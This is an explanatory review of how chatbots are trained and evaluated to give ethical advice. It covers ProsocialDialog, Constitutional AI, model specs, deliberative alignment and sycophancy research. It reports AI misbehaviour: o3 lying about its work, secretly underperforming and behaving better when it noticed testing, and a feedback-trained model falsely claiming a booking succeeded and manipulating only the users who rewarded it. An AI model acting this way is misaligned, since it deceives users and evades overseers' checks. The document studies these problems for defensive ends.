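For *PROSOCIALDIALOG*, Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers and GPT-3 write 58,137 multi-turn conversations together. GPT-3 played the speaker who says something problematic, because writing toxic remarks could harm the crowdworkers. They took the opening situations from three existing collections of wrong acts and prejudiced statements.

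For each dialogue, GPT-3 drafted an opening remark, a question about it and an answer. A worker then chose or wrote one or two rules of thumb and used them to write a reply. GPT-3 answered, and a worker replied again. The researchers told workers to show empathy and suggest better alternatives. Three other workers checked each dialogue for incoherent or harsh messages, and the researchers had 13.9% redone after the first check.

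A separate set of labels shows how carefully a chatbot should treat each remark. "Casual" means that nothing is wrong, "needs caution" covers rude, biased or unethical remarks, and "needs intervention" covers emergencies that call for human help. Three annotators labelled each remark and gave a reason. They agreed well above chance but still differed often (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49). One vote for "needs intervention" was enough to give a remark that label, because missing an emergency could be harmful.

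In one dialogue, the first speaker wants to cause a panic by pulling a fire alarm as a prank. The label is "needs caution", and the worker's rule is "It's wrong to pull a fire alarm when there's no fire." The reply applies the rule by calling the plan a mean way to waste time and advising the speaker to drop it. The speaker immediately agrees, and the label changes to "casual". The worker then adds reasons: a false alarm is a crime, disrupts people's lives and wastes the fire department's resources. This dialogue gives a model an example of how to object to a bad idea and explain why. However, the speaker gives in after a single reply, which people in a real argument may not do.

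Kim and colleagues trained a chatbot called Prost on these dialogues together with six sets of ordinary conversation. They included the ordinary conversations because a chatbot trained on ProsocialDialog alone might object too readily. One version of Prost writes a rule before its reply, and the other writes only the reply. On 400 examples from ProsocialDialog, raters judged the first version more prosocial than GPT-3 in 63.4% of comparisons and less prosocial in 9.3%, with ties in the rest. Against InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences, the figures were 51.9% and 11.9%. Unlike its competitors, Prost had trained on similar dialogues, so part of its lead reflects practice on this kind of test.

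As a test on unfamiliar material, the chatbots replied to offensive Reddit threads from ToxiChat. Classifiers labelled whether each reply agreed with the offensive comment and whether the reply itself was offensive.

| Model | Agrees | Disagrees | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blender | 24.2% | 14.0% | 19.6% |
| GPT-3 | 18.6% | 11.2% | 41.0% |
| InstructGPT | 6.7% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Prost, reply only | 7.3% | 14.8% | 6.0% |
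| Prost, rule and reply | 4.6% | 38.7% | 19.3% |

Prost learned to disagree, which models trained on filtered data or polite conversation had not. Disagreement rose sharply when Prost wrote the rule before its reply. The offensiveness score rose too, perhaps because the classifier flags replies that repeat an insult in order to reject it, such as one saying it is wrong to think of gay people as animals. InstructGPT was the least offensive and mostly stayed neutral, which a user may take as approval.

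### Whose rules are they?

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the wisdom of the crowd is not the same as moral correctness, and note that majorities have used their norms to justify oppressing minorities. The previous section described this problem with Reddit users, and it remains when people are paid to write the replies. All the workers lived in the United States or Canada, and of those who answered a survey, 62% leaned liberal and 73% identified as White.

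One of their own dialogues shows how a popular rule can lead to poor advice. A speaker wants to cut ties with her grandmother and aunt, and the worker's rule is that families should try to work out their problems. The speaker says these relatives cut her out of their lives after she had an abortion. The worker replies, "Family should always be there for one another no matter what." Many people would endorse that as a general principle, but here it puts the duty to reconcile on the person whom the family rejected. The worker expresses sympathy for how they treated her only after she says they threw her out onto the street, and even then advises her to try to forgive them.

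In response, Kim and colleagues published each annotator's labels so that other researchers can study the disagreements, and they included material from a collection of biased posts so that the dialogues argue against prejudice towards minorities. They also used a separate model, Canary, to write rules, which developers can update when norms change. These measures make the moral assumptions easier to inspect and change, but they do not show which assumptions are right, and someone still has to decide when a rule needs changing.

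Ziems and colleagues defend their corpus differently, presenting the rules as descriptions of how some people would judge a chatbot's answer and warning against treating them as moral advice. The estimates of global agreement and the ratings of severity are meant to show where opinions differ. This answers the objection as long as researchers use the corpus to study moral opinion, but a chatbot trained on it gives users advice based on the rules. The agreement estimates are American crowdworkers' guesses about world opinion, and in *MoralDial* they helped decide what the chatbot should say. *MoralDial* left out revised answers whose rules had low estimated agreement, and scored chatbots against the rules with the highest estimated agreement and severity.

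Written rules still have an advantage over an unlabelled corpus. A critic can read "Families should try to work out problems with each other", point to a case where it fails and propose an exception, which nobody can do with a pattern spread across millions of Reddit replies.

### Training from written principles

Kim and colleagues also used Canary to change models' replies without retraining the models. They added Canary's rules to the prompts of GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and raters preferred the resulting replies about two to three times as often as replies without the rules. With the rules, GPT-3 matched InstructGPT overall and beat it on prosociality. The next step was to have a language model apply a fixed set of principles and produce the training data itself.

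Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), at the developer Anthropic, described such a method in *Constitutional AI*. In the first stage, a chatbot answers a harmful request, criticises its answer according to a written principle and rewrites it. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to give the rewritten answer directly. In the second stage, the model chooses which of two answers better follows a principle. These choices replace human labels for harmlessness in preference training, but human raters still compare answers for helpfulness. The resulting chatbot tended to explain its objections to harmful requests instead of evading them, which is closer to Prost's behaviour than to changing the subject.

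The principles have since grown into long public documents. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. In it, Anthropic mainly explains the values it wants Claude to hold and relies on Claude's judgement to apply them, but also sets a few absolute prohibitions. It asks Claude to be honest and to avoid flattery. Anthropic says Claude uses the constitution to generate training material, including conversations where it applies, suitable answers, and rankings of possible answers.

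When instructions conflict, OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of companies that build products on its models, then the user's. It also includes a rule against sycophancy and illustrates many of its rules with good and bad replies. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model was trained with a similar method, using a charter.

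OpenAI described one way to train on such a document in *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan and colleagues, 2024). A model receives a request and the relevant safety rules, reasons about how the rules apply, and writes an answer. A second model, also given the rules, scores the results, and the developer keeps those that score well. The developer then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the chatbot on these results, so it has to learn to recall and apply the rules unaided. Reinforcement learning follows, with the second model again scoring the answers.

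Evidence suggests that this kind of training can change behaviour considerably, at least the behaviour it targets. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) taught OpenAI's o3 model principles against covert actions, such as lying about its work or secretly underperforming. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across test situations that differed from the training examples. But the model often recognised that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so the improvement in real use may be smaller. They also did not test moral advice, where people disagree more about what counts as a failure than they do about lying.

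Conflicts between principles are harder to train for. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) compared how twelve models from four developers answered more than 300,000 generated requests that force a choice between values. The answers differed strongly in more than 70,000 cases. Different developers may want different behaviour, so disagreement alone does not prove that training failed. The researchers also found cases in which a specification contradicted itself or was so open to interpretation that very different answers could comply.

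The colleague with the false expense claims is a case of this kind. Honesty is a reason to tell the manager, but fairness may be a reason to talk to the colleague first, and care for the user means considering whether the colleague could retaliate. A document can name all three values without ranking them for this case. How the model that writes the training answers weighs them depends on its own earlier training on human text and human preferences.

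People therefore make judgements before any training answer exists, when a developer's staff choose the principles, decide which conflicts to settle in advance and select the requests the model will practise on. People also check a sample of the answers and decide whether the scoring model has applied the principles as intended. These decisions involve far fewer people than the 212 crowdworkers who built ProsocialDialog, and each decision can affect millions of conversations.

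## Do users' chats and ratings give better guidance?

A developer's staff can write only a limited number of principles, but the users of a popular chatbot send it millions of messages and react to its answers. Records of these conversations avoid one fault of forum data, because the second speaker is answering as an assistant. Developers can train a new model to imitate the logged answers, or use the reactions to work out which answers were good. Reactions can be explicit, such as a click on a thumbs-up button, or implicit, such as a long or cheerful reply that a developer interprets as approval.

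### What chat logs contain

For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered the public free access to ChatGPT and collected a million conversations from users who agreed to share them. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected from a demonstration website and from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare the answers of two unnamed chatbots.

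People mostly use these sites to get something done. Help with writing is the most common request in WildChat. Programming is a common topic in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where conversations average about two exchanges. Both collections also contain abuse and sexual material. Automatic tools flagged roughly 10% of users' messages and 7% of the chatbot's replies in WildChat as toxic.

The roles are right, but a chatbot wrote one side of every conversation. A model that learns from WildChat's answers by supervised fine-tuning imitates an older version of ChatGPT, including its mistakes. The users are also not typical, since a free site that requires no account attracts people who want to stay anonymous. Each log ends when the user leaves. If a chatbot advises someone to ignore a colleague's false expense claims, the user may write "thanks, that's a relief", but the log will not include what happened at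 the firm afterwards.

### Learning from BlenderBot 3's users

Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 online in August 2022 for adults in the United States, who could rate each reply with a thumbs up or down. Some users chatted and rated sincerely, while others tried to provoke offensive replies or gave false feedback. *Learning from Data in the Mixed Adversarial Non-Adversarial Case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of detecting these trolls. Methods that used a user's whole record worked better than those based on one message at a time. Filtering by author had worked less well on Reddit data, but deliberate false feedback comes from a few people who give it repeatedly.

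In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), Meta's researchers used the conversations and ratings to train an updated chatbot, BlenderBot 3x. People preferred it to the original, and it gave safer replies in difficult conversations. User data can improve a chatbot if the developer screens out hostile users. Sincere users' reactions can still mislead the developer, because they depend on more than the quality of the reply.

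Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested several user reactions as signs of a good chatbot message, using 3.1 million BlenderBot messages and as many from users. For each reaction, they labelled a chatbot message good if the user's next message met a condition, such as having at least 20 words. They trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation up to that point. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate replies and sent the one the classifier scored highest. Crowdworkers compared these replies with the ordinary chatbot's. GPT-3.5 labelled undesirable behaviour, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

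| Condition for a good message | Comparisons won minus lost (percentage points) | Controversial | Unfriendly | Insincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 20.0% |
| User replied at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 21.0% |
| Reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| Reply of at least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 19.0% |
| Positive reply of at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 20.0% |
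| Joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 22.5% |

Choosing replies that were likely to get any answer made the chatbot more controversial and unfriendly but did not make people prefer it. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot was provoking users into writing back. The 20-word condition had the largest lead in the comparisons but also produced more unfriendly replies, so a developer who looked only at the comparisons would have chosen it.

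The joyful condition halved the share of controversial replies. It also had the highest share of insincere replies, but the 2.5-point increase could be due to chance. Pang and colleagues note that avoiding controversy could prevent discussion of serious matters such as social injustice. A user who asks whether to report a colleague may also need an answer that doesn't make them happy.

### When ratings reward flattery

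Explicit ratings seem to avoid this guesswork because users say directly whether an answer was good, but the person rating advice is often the person whose conduct is in question. For example, if a chatbot assures a user that she was right to shout at her sister, she can reward the answer with a thumbs up, but her sister has no way to rate it.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. It explained why in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy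 in check. It also believed that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's routine tests had not caught the problem. The model did well on automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. Its account is good evidence that users can be satisfied with a chatbot that has become worse. It is weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a separate test of each.

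In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of ratings. They used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to get good ratings from users played by another language model, in situations including therapy-like conversations, booking help and requests for advice. The chatbot reliably learned harmful ways of pleasing users, such as claiming that a failed booking had succeeded or encouraging drug use by someone with an addiction.

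In one version, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded manipulation. The chatbot learned to recognise them and behaved properly with the others, so checking a random sample of its conversations could easily have missed the problem. Adding safety training, or using a language model to remove bad conversations from the training data, helped in some situations but led to subtler manipulation in others.

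Williams and colleagues chose how their simulated users would respond, so the experiment does not show how many real people would reward such behaviour. But developers cannot rely on the average user's good sense, because the experiment shows that a chatbot can learn during training to find and exploit a small group of users.

### How preference training can amplify agreement

These cases suggest that preference training causes sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when it would. They define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. In their analysis, training looks for new answer probabilities that bring a high average reward (the reward model's score) without moving too far from the old ones. The best solution multiplies each old probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

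P_new(answer) = P_old(answer) × e^(β × reward) / Z

Here β sets how strongly training pursues the reward, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Let p be the old probability of agreeing with the false belief. Let M_agree be the average of e^(β × reward) over agreeing answers, and M_correct the same average over answers that correct the user. Then

change in P(agree) = p × (1 − p) × (M_agree − M_correct) / Z

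Suppose a user wrongly insists that padding an expense claim is legal, and the model agrees 20% of the time (p = 0.2). If agreeing gets a reward of 1 and correcting the user gets 0, training with β = 1 raises agreement to 40%, and β = 2 raises it to 65%. With the rewards swapped, β = 1 lowers agreement to 8%. Because of the factor p × (1 − p), training changes little when the model already agrees almost always or almost never.

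When β is small, training increases the share of whichever group of answers has the higher average reward. When β is larger, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. For example, if one in ten agreeing answers scores 5, the rest score −1, and all corrections score 0, agreeing answers have the lower average, −0.4. Training with a very small β then reduces agreement, but training with β = 1 greatly increases it.

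The reward model learns from raters' comparisons of answers. A standard model assumes that the difference between two answers' rewards equals the log-odds of a rater preferring the first, which is the logarithm of the probability that the rater prefers it divided by the probability that the rater prefers the second. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction show which kind raters favour, so Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds of raters preferring the agreeing answer across all such pairs. If this average is positive and the model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than corrections.

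A few corrections that raters strongly prefer can outweigh a mild general preference for agreement when a reward model is trained. For example, if the agreeing answer wins 55% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, its average log-odds are about −0.11 and the reward favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several ordinary answers increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. A model that had gone through reinforcement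 learning was also more sycophantic than its predecessor.

The reward models scored corrections higher than agreement on most questions, so the argument does not imply that preference training always makes a chatbot more sycophantic. All the questions had factual answers, whereas on a question about loyalty or fairness, raters have no reference answer to keep them from rewarding agreement.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts, as users do when they give a thumbs-up, will favour agreement more than independent raters do, because they may believe a mistaken claim in the prompt. The researchers did not test this, but it is a reason for developers to have other people rate a sample of the same answers.

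The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the expense example with β = 1, a penalty of 1, applied perfectly, would keep agreement at 20%, the rate before preference training, but would not lower it further. The developer would also need a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement, which is difficult when users only hint at what they think.

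### Tracing three models through training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied the source of that earlier sycophancy by testing saved versions of three open models: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), Olmo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). Their results challenge the common view that preference training is the main cause.

They used three tests, each scored as a percentage, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy. In the first, a user disputes the model's correct answer to a mathematical or medical question, sometimes with an invented citation, and the score is how often the model switches to a wrong answer. In the second, the opinion test, users describe themselves and their views before asking the model to take a side, and a score of 50% would be neutral. The third, on advice, uses ELEPHANT, a benchmark of excessive support for the user's self-image.

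| Test and model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed answers: SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Disputed answers: Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Disputed answers: Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions: SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions: Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
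| Opinions: Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice: SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice: Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice: Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the model's score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for Olmo 3 on opinions, came in the next stage, when the developers rewarded answers that a program could check.

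The 92% figure understates the importance of preference training in some cases. On opinions, a model that ignored the user's view would still agree with it about half the time. Counting only agreement above 50%, Tülu 3 after fine-tuning already had 83% of the excess it had after preference training. Tülu 3 gained 19.9 points on this test between pre-training and the end of preference training, and preference training supplied 7.2 of them, more than a third.

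The average for advice leaves out two measures that changed in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues also tested answers to posts where Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Preference training raised the share of Olmo 3's answers that avoided direct guidance from 65.8% to 83.9%, and cut the share that accepted the writer's framing from 87.7% to 70.5%.

The effect of supervised fine-tuning also differed across the three tests. It sharply increased sycophancy on opinions and advice, but all three models gave in less often on disputed facts after fine-tuning than after pre-training. Sycophancy therefore probably has more than one cause. Learning to behave as a helpful assistant may make a model better at defending a calculation but more likely to take a user's side in a quarrel.

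### Which training data look sycophantic?

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Yang and colleagues compared these numbers for sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to 450 opinion questions and took the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". They then measured how far the answers in each training dataset pointed in that direction.

The four highest-scoring datasets for each model came from supervised fine-tuning. For SmolLM3, the top three were a set of summaries, a general instruction set called OpenHermes 2.5 and a set of rewriting tasks. For Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, most of the top datasets were mathematics and programming exercises, many of them written around invented characters.

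None of these leading datasets is a log of real conversations. WildChat, which is one, ranked 18th of 54 datasets for Olmo 3 and 14th of 29 for Tülu 3, and does not appear in SmolLM3's list. Dialogues written by volunteers (OpenAssistant) and replies from Reddit both scored below average for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, although Yang and colleagues warn that the style of human writing affects the score.

The ranking for Olmo 3 is hard to accept as a ranking of flattery because its top dataset is school mathematics. One typical answer explains how to work out the average weight of a farmer's cows. Yang and colleagues observe that high-scoring material tends to contain named people and cheerful words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may partly measure tone. To check the direction, they added it to the models' internal numbers while the models answered 20 prompts that invited flattery. A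 language-model judge scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The score rose from 23.0 to 49.5 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3, but only from 27.2 to 28.0 for Olmo 3.

Tülu 3's ranking also changed almost completely when Yang and colleagues used the pre-trained model to compute it. They did not retrain any model without the top datasets, which would directly test whether those datasets cause sycophancy. Their result about quantity is safer. On average, fine-tuning answers scored about as high as the preference data for SmolLM3 and somewhat lower for Olmo 3, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples.

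### Do the findings conflict?

Shapira and colleagues explain which way preference training will push a model that already agrees with users some of the time, while Yang and colleagues measure sycophancy at each stage. Sycophancy increased in four of nine cases, which fits a theory in which the direction of change depends on the reward and the question. The factor p × (1 − p) may also explain why SmolLM3 stayed at 91.8% on opinions, since a model that nearly always agrees has little room to change.

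Yang and colleagues found that in all three models' preference data, the chosen answers pointed further in the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones, as the theory requires. The difference was small, as were most of the changes in behaviour.

Yang and colleagues suggest that developers' choices of training data may matter more than human preferences. But the preference data in these three recipes came largely from models. Tülu 3's developers had GPT-4o rate answers, for example, and one of SmolLM3's two preference sets pairs answers from a large and a small version of the model Qwen3. The results therefore show little about training on the ratings of real users, which OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training. All three models are also much smaller than leading commercial chatbots, so the results may not generalise to those.

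Yang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models wrote many of the example answers in the fine-tuning data, and that those models had already been through preference training. WildChat's answers, for example, came from ChatGPT. A small model can therefore pick up the effects of human ratings during fine-tuning, before its own preference training begins, and comparing the model's training stages would not reveal this.

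Human ratings lean towards agreement, though not strongly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to label how far each answer in three preference datasets validated the user's claim, and whether the claim deserved it. Two answers to the same message most often validated the claim equally. When they differed, people more often preferred the more validating one, by a margin of 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's crowdworker data, 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which covers annotators in five countries.

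This preference for validation is partly reasonable, because many users' claims are true. It is troubling when users make invalid claims about morality or relationships. For those claims, the margin in favour of validation was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 points in the crowdworker data and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Arena voters judge answers to their own messages, so their result fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, people and instructions. The Arena result is a reason not to treat users' votes as a measure of quality for ethical advice.

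Shapira and colleagues regard supervision by written rules or by models as a way to avoid raters' biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that such supervision can introduce the same bias. They had a language model write scoring instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. One set rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model with a language-model judge that followed either these instructions or a version favouring the opposite value.

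After 1,000 training steps, models that learned from the original instructions agreed inappropriately in an average of 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for models that learned from the opposite versions. The rate was higher with the original instructions for all 20 values, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues had selected values likely to show this difference. Another 20 values, chosen at random, gave mixed results. Training on a principle that sounds kind can therefore make a model more flattering, depending on how someone turns the principle into a scoring rule.

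Some sycophancy appears only when a chatbot is in use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of an invented user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by between 0.3 percentage points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 (GPT-4o Mini), with an average of 7.0. A profile of someone other than the user made little difference. OpenAI also noticed that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. Developers will miss this effect if they test a chatbot only on messages from users it knows nothing about.

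## Why is human rating of chatbots slow and expensive?

Users' votes can favour flattery, so developers also pay people with no stake in a conversation to rate it. The cost depends on how many ratings a study needs, how long each takes and what the raters earn. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) write in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* that human evaluation is generally the most reliable method, but is expensive, slow and inconsistent. Even one person's scores may vary with mood. They consider human rating impractical for the frequent tests developers run while building a model.

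### Choosing a design

A rater can judge each reply or the whole conversation. Judging each reply shows where a conversation went wrong, but can miss contradictions between replies that each look fine alone. An overall judgement covers such faults, but may depend too much on how the conversation ended. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, found that ratings of later replies tended to be more closely related to the final score.

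Researchers must also decide whether raters should score each chatbot separately or compare two. People differ in what they mean by a score of 4 out of 5. Smith and colleagues found that scores varied so much from day to day, perhaps because different workers were online, that they had to collect scores for all their chatbots at the same time. Comparisons don't require a shared scale, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 6 for four chatbots to 45 for ten.

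Raters can chat with the chatbot or read a conversation that someone else had with it. Chatting is closer to real use, but the rater has to write half the conversation while judging the other half. Reading is faster, and researchers can show the same conversation to many people. But readers can't know how the conversation felt to the user.

### Five methods compared

Smith and colleagues tried five methods on four versions of Blender. The standard version has 2.7 billion parameters and writes at least 20 tokens per reply. They compared it with one that could write shorter replies, one with only 90 million parameters, and one trained on Reddit but not on crowd-written dialogues.

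In two of the methods, crowdworkers chatted with a single chatbot, marked each reply as good or not, and gave a score from 1 to 5 at the end. In another, two chatbots each offered a reply at every turn, and the worker picked the one that would continue the conversation. In the last two, workers read two finished conversations side by side, which were either chats with people or "self-chats", in which a chatbot talked to itself. The table shows how often each method favoured the standard version when the question was which chatbot the worker would prefer for a long conversation.

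| Method | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against the Reddit-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking between replies while chatting | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Comparing two chats with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Comparing two self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Marking each reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Scoring the whole chat | 58% | 60% | 71% |

The method that produced the widest gap was different for each pair of chatbots. Smith and colleagues suggest that differences in length stand out when two conversations are side by side. Replies that make no sense are most obvious to someone in the middle of a chat, which may explain the 93%. The large and small models differed only slightly, and raters may need a whole conversation to notice the difference. These explanations are tentative, since each rests on a single pair of chatbots. Mixing ratings from two methods gave a reasonable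 compromise, but did not beat the best single method for every pair.

The percentages also aren't fully comparable. For the 93%, Smith and colleagues ignored the first reply and counted which chatbot won more turns in each conversation. When every choice counts equally, the figure is 80%. They had reason to ignore the first reply. The large model won only 26% of choices against the small one there, apparently because it opened with "Hi" or "Hello" less often.

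Smith and colleagues expected the standard version to be best, so they considered a method better if it showed a wider gap between versions. But workers who preferred the standard version to the one with shorter replies often gave reasons such as "detailed" and "information". A method that makes length easy to see could also lead raters to favor padding, so a wide gap does not show that they chose the better advice.

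Smith and colleagues asked raters three questions, about preference, humanness and interest. Picking between replies took an average of 5.7 hours of work per question for each pair of chatbots, and comparing dialogues took 6.0, so asking all three questions about three pairs takes more than 50 hours with either method. Scoring took 4.4 hours per chatbot for all three questions together, or about 18 hours for the four versions. But developers can't choose a method by hours alone, because scoring was less able to detect the difference in length.

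### Labelling specific errors

A developer can't tell from a low overall score what to fix. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, instead asked raters whether each reply showed specific behaviours, such as contradicting an earlier statement, ignoring the user or reacting badly to someone's emotions. Students held 400 conversations, averaging 30 messages each, with four chatbots. Professional annotators then labelled the behaviours and rated the conversations with 1-to-5 scores and comparisons.

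The annotators agreed more often on most behaviour labels than on the scores and comparisons. The labels also distinguished the chatbots better. With 32 conversations per chatbot, the label for false factual claims showed a statistically significant difference in all six pairs of chatbots, and the labels for self-contradiction and lack of empathy each showed one in five pairs. Overall quality scores for whole conversations and direct comparisons of quality each showed a significant difference in only one pair.

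Applying the final set of detailed labels took annotators a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation. Scoring the whole conversation on eight qualities took 2.8 minutes, and scoring every reply on those qualities took 19.9. At the $20 an hour that Finch and colleagues aimed to pay, labelling all 400 conversations once would cost roughly $2,000, and scoring each one as a whole would cost about $370. Finch and colleagues consider whole-conversation scores perhaps the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality, but recommend adding the labels to find specific weaknesses.

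The label for insulting or hateful replies showed no differences, because the chatbots almost never insulted these cooperative students. Detecting rare failures takes a large sample. If 1% of a chatbot's replies endorse something harmful, a researcher must read about 300 randomly chosen replies to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### Can readers spot the bot?

Another way to save time is to have chatbots talk to one another instead of to people. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020) did this in *Spot The Bot* and mixed the resulting conversations with conversations between people. Crowdworkers read the opening exchanges and marked each speaker as human or bot, or said they were unsure. The chatbot that most often passed as human won.

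Each annotation took 18 to 26 seconds on average, whereas experts needed two to four minutes to hold a conversation with a chatbot. Deriu and colleagues estimated that ranking two chatbots takes 16 minutes, based on 40 annotations of 24 seconds each. This assumes one annotation per conversation, but in their experiment two people rated each of three excerpts from a conversation. At six annotations per conversation, 40 conversations would take about 96 minutes.

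Deriu and colleagues knew which speakers were human, so they could measure each worker's accuracy. Guessing would give 50%. Workers averaged 77%, 63% and 69% on three sets of conversations, and 9.1%, 7.5% and 22.8% of them did worse than guessing. The highest share came from the set with stronger chatbots, so some of these workers may have been careful but had a hard task. When the researchers removed everyone below 75%, the rankings stayed the same, although fewer differences were statistically significant.

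Ethical advice can't be checked this way, because no record shows whether a user should have reported a colleague's false expense claims. Spot The Bot quickly ranks chatbots by how human they seem, but developers need another test for whether the chatbots' advice is good.

### How many comparisons does a study need?

Suppose people really prefer chatbot A to chatbot B 55% of the time. A small sample could easily show an even split, or a lead for B. Researchers commonly plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference between equally good chatbots. If p is the true preference, the number of comparisons is approximately

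n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level (two-sided) and 80% power. For p = 0.55, the formula gives (0.98 + 0.42)² / 0.05², or about 780 comparisons. The denominator is the square of the difference from an even split, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many comparisons.

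Smith and colleagues' comparisons of finished 12-message conversations took about 67 seconds each. Finch and colleagues report 4.4 minutes per dialogue for comparisons of conversations averaging 30 messages. The table assumes that the 4.4 minutes covers a whole pair; if it covers only one dialogue, the last column doubles. Both costs use Finch and colleagues' rate of $20 an hour.

| True preference for A | Comparisons needed | Short conversations | Long conversations |
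|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 0.9 hours, $17 | 3.4 hours, $69 |
| 60% | 194 | 3.6 hours, $72 | 14 hours, $285 |
| 55% | 780 | 15 hours, $290 | 57 hours, $1,140 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 91 hours, $1,820 | 359 hours, $7,190 |

Smith and colleagues collected an average of 324 ratings for each comparison of finished dialogues. Even if those ratings were all independent, a study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if raters truly preferred one chatbot about 58% of the time or more. A small study that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that two chatbots are equally good.

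The formula assumes that every comparison is independent, which is expensive to achieve. With 28 conversations from each chatbot, researchers can form 784 pairs, enough in theory to detect a 55% preference. But a single conversation that happens to go badly affects 28 of those comparisons. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that reusing conversations this way means judging the chatbots on a small and possibly unrepresentative set.

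Using a new pair of conversations for each comparison would require 1,560 conversations. Finch and colleagues gave students a $5 gift card for every six conversations. At that rate, the conversations would cost $1,300, more than the $1,140 for reading and comparing them. Neither sum includes the platform's fees, discarded work or the researchers' time.

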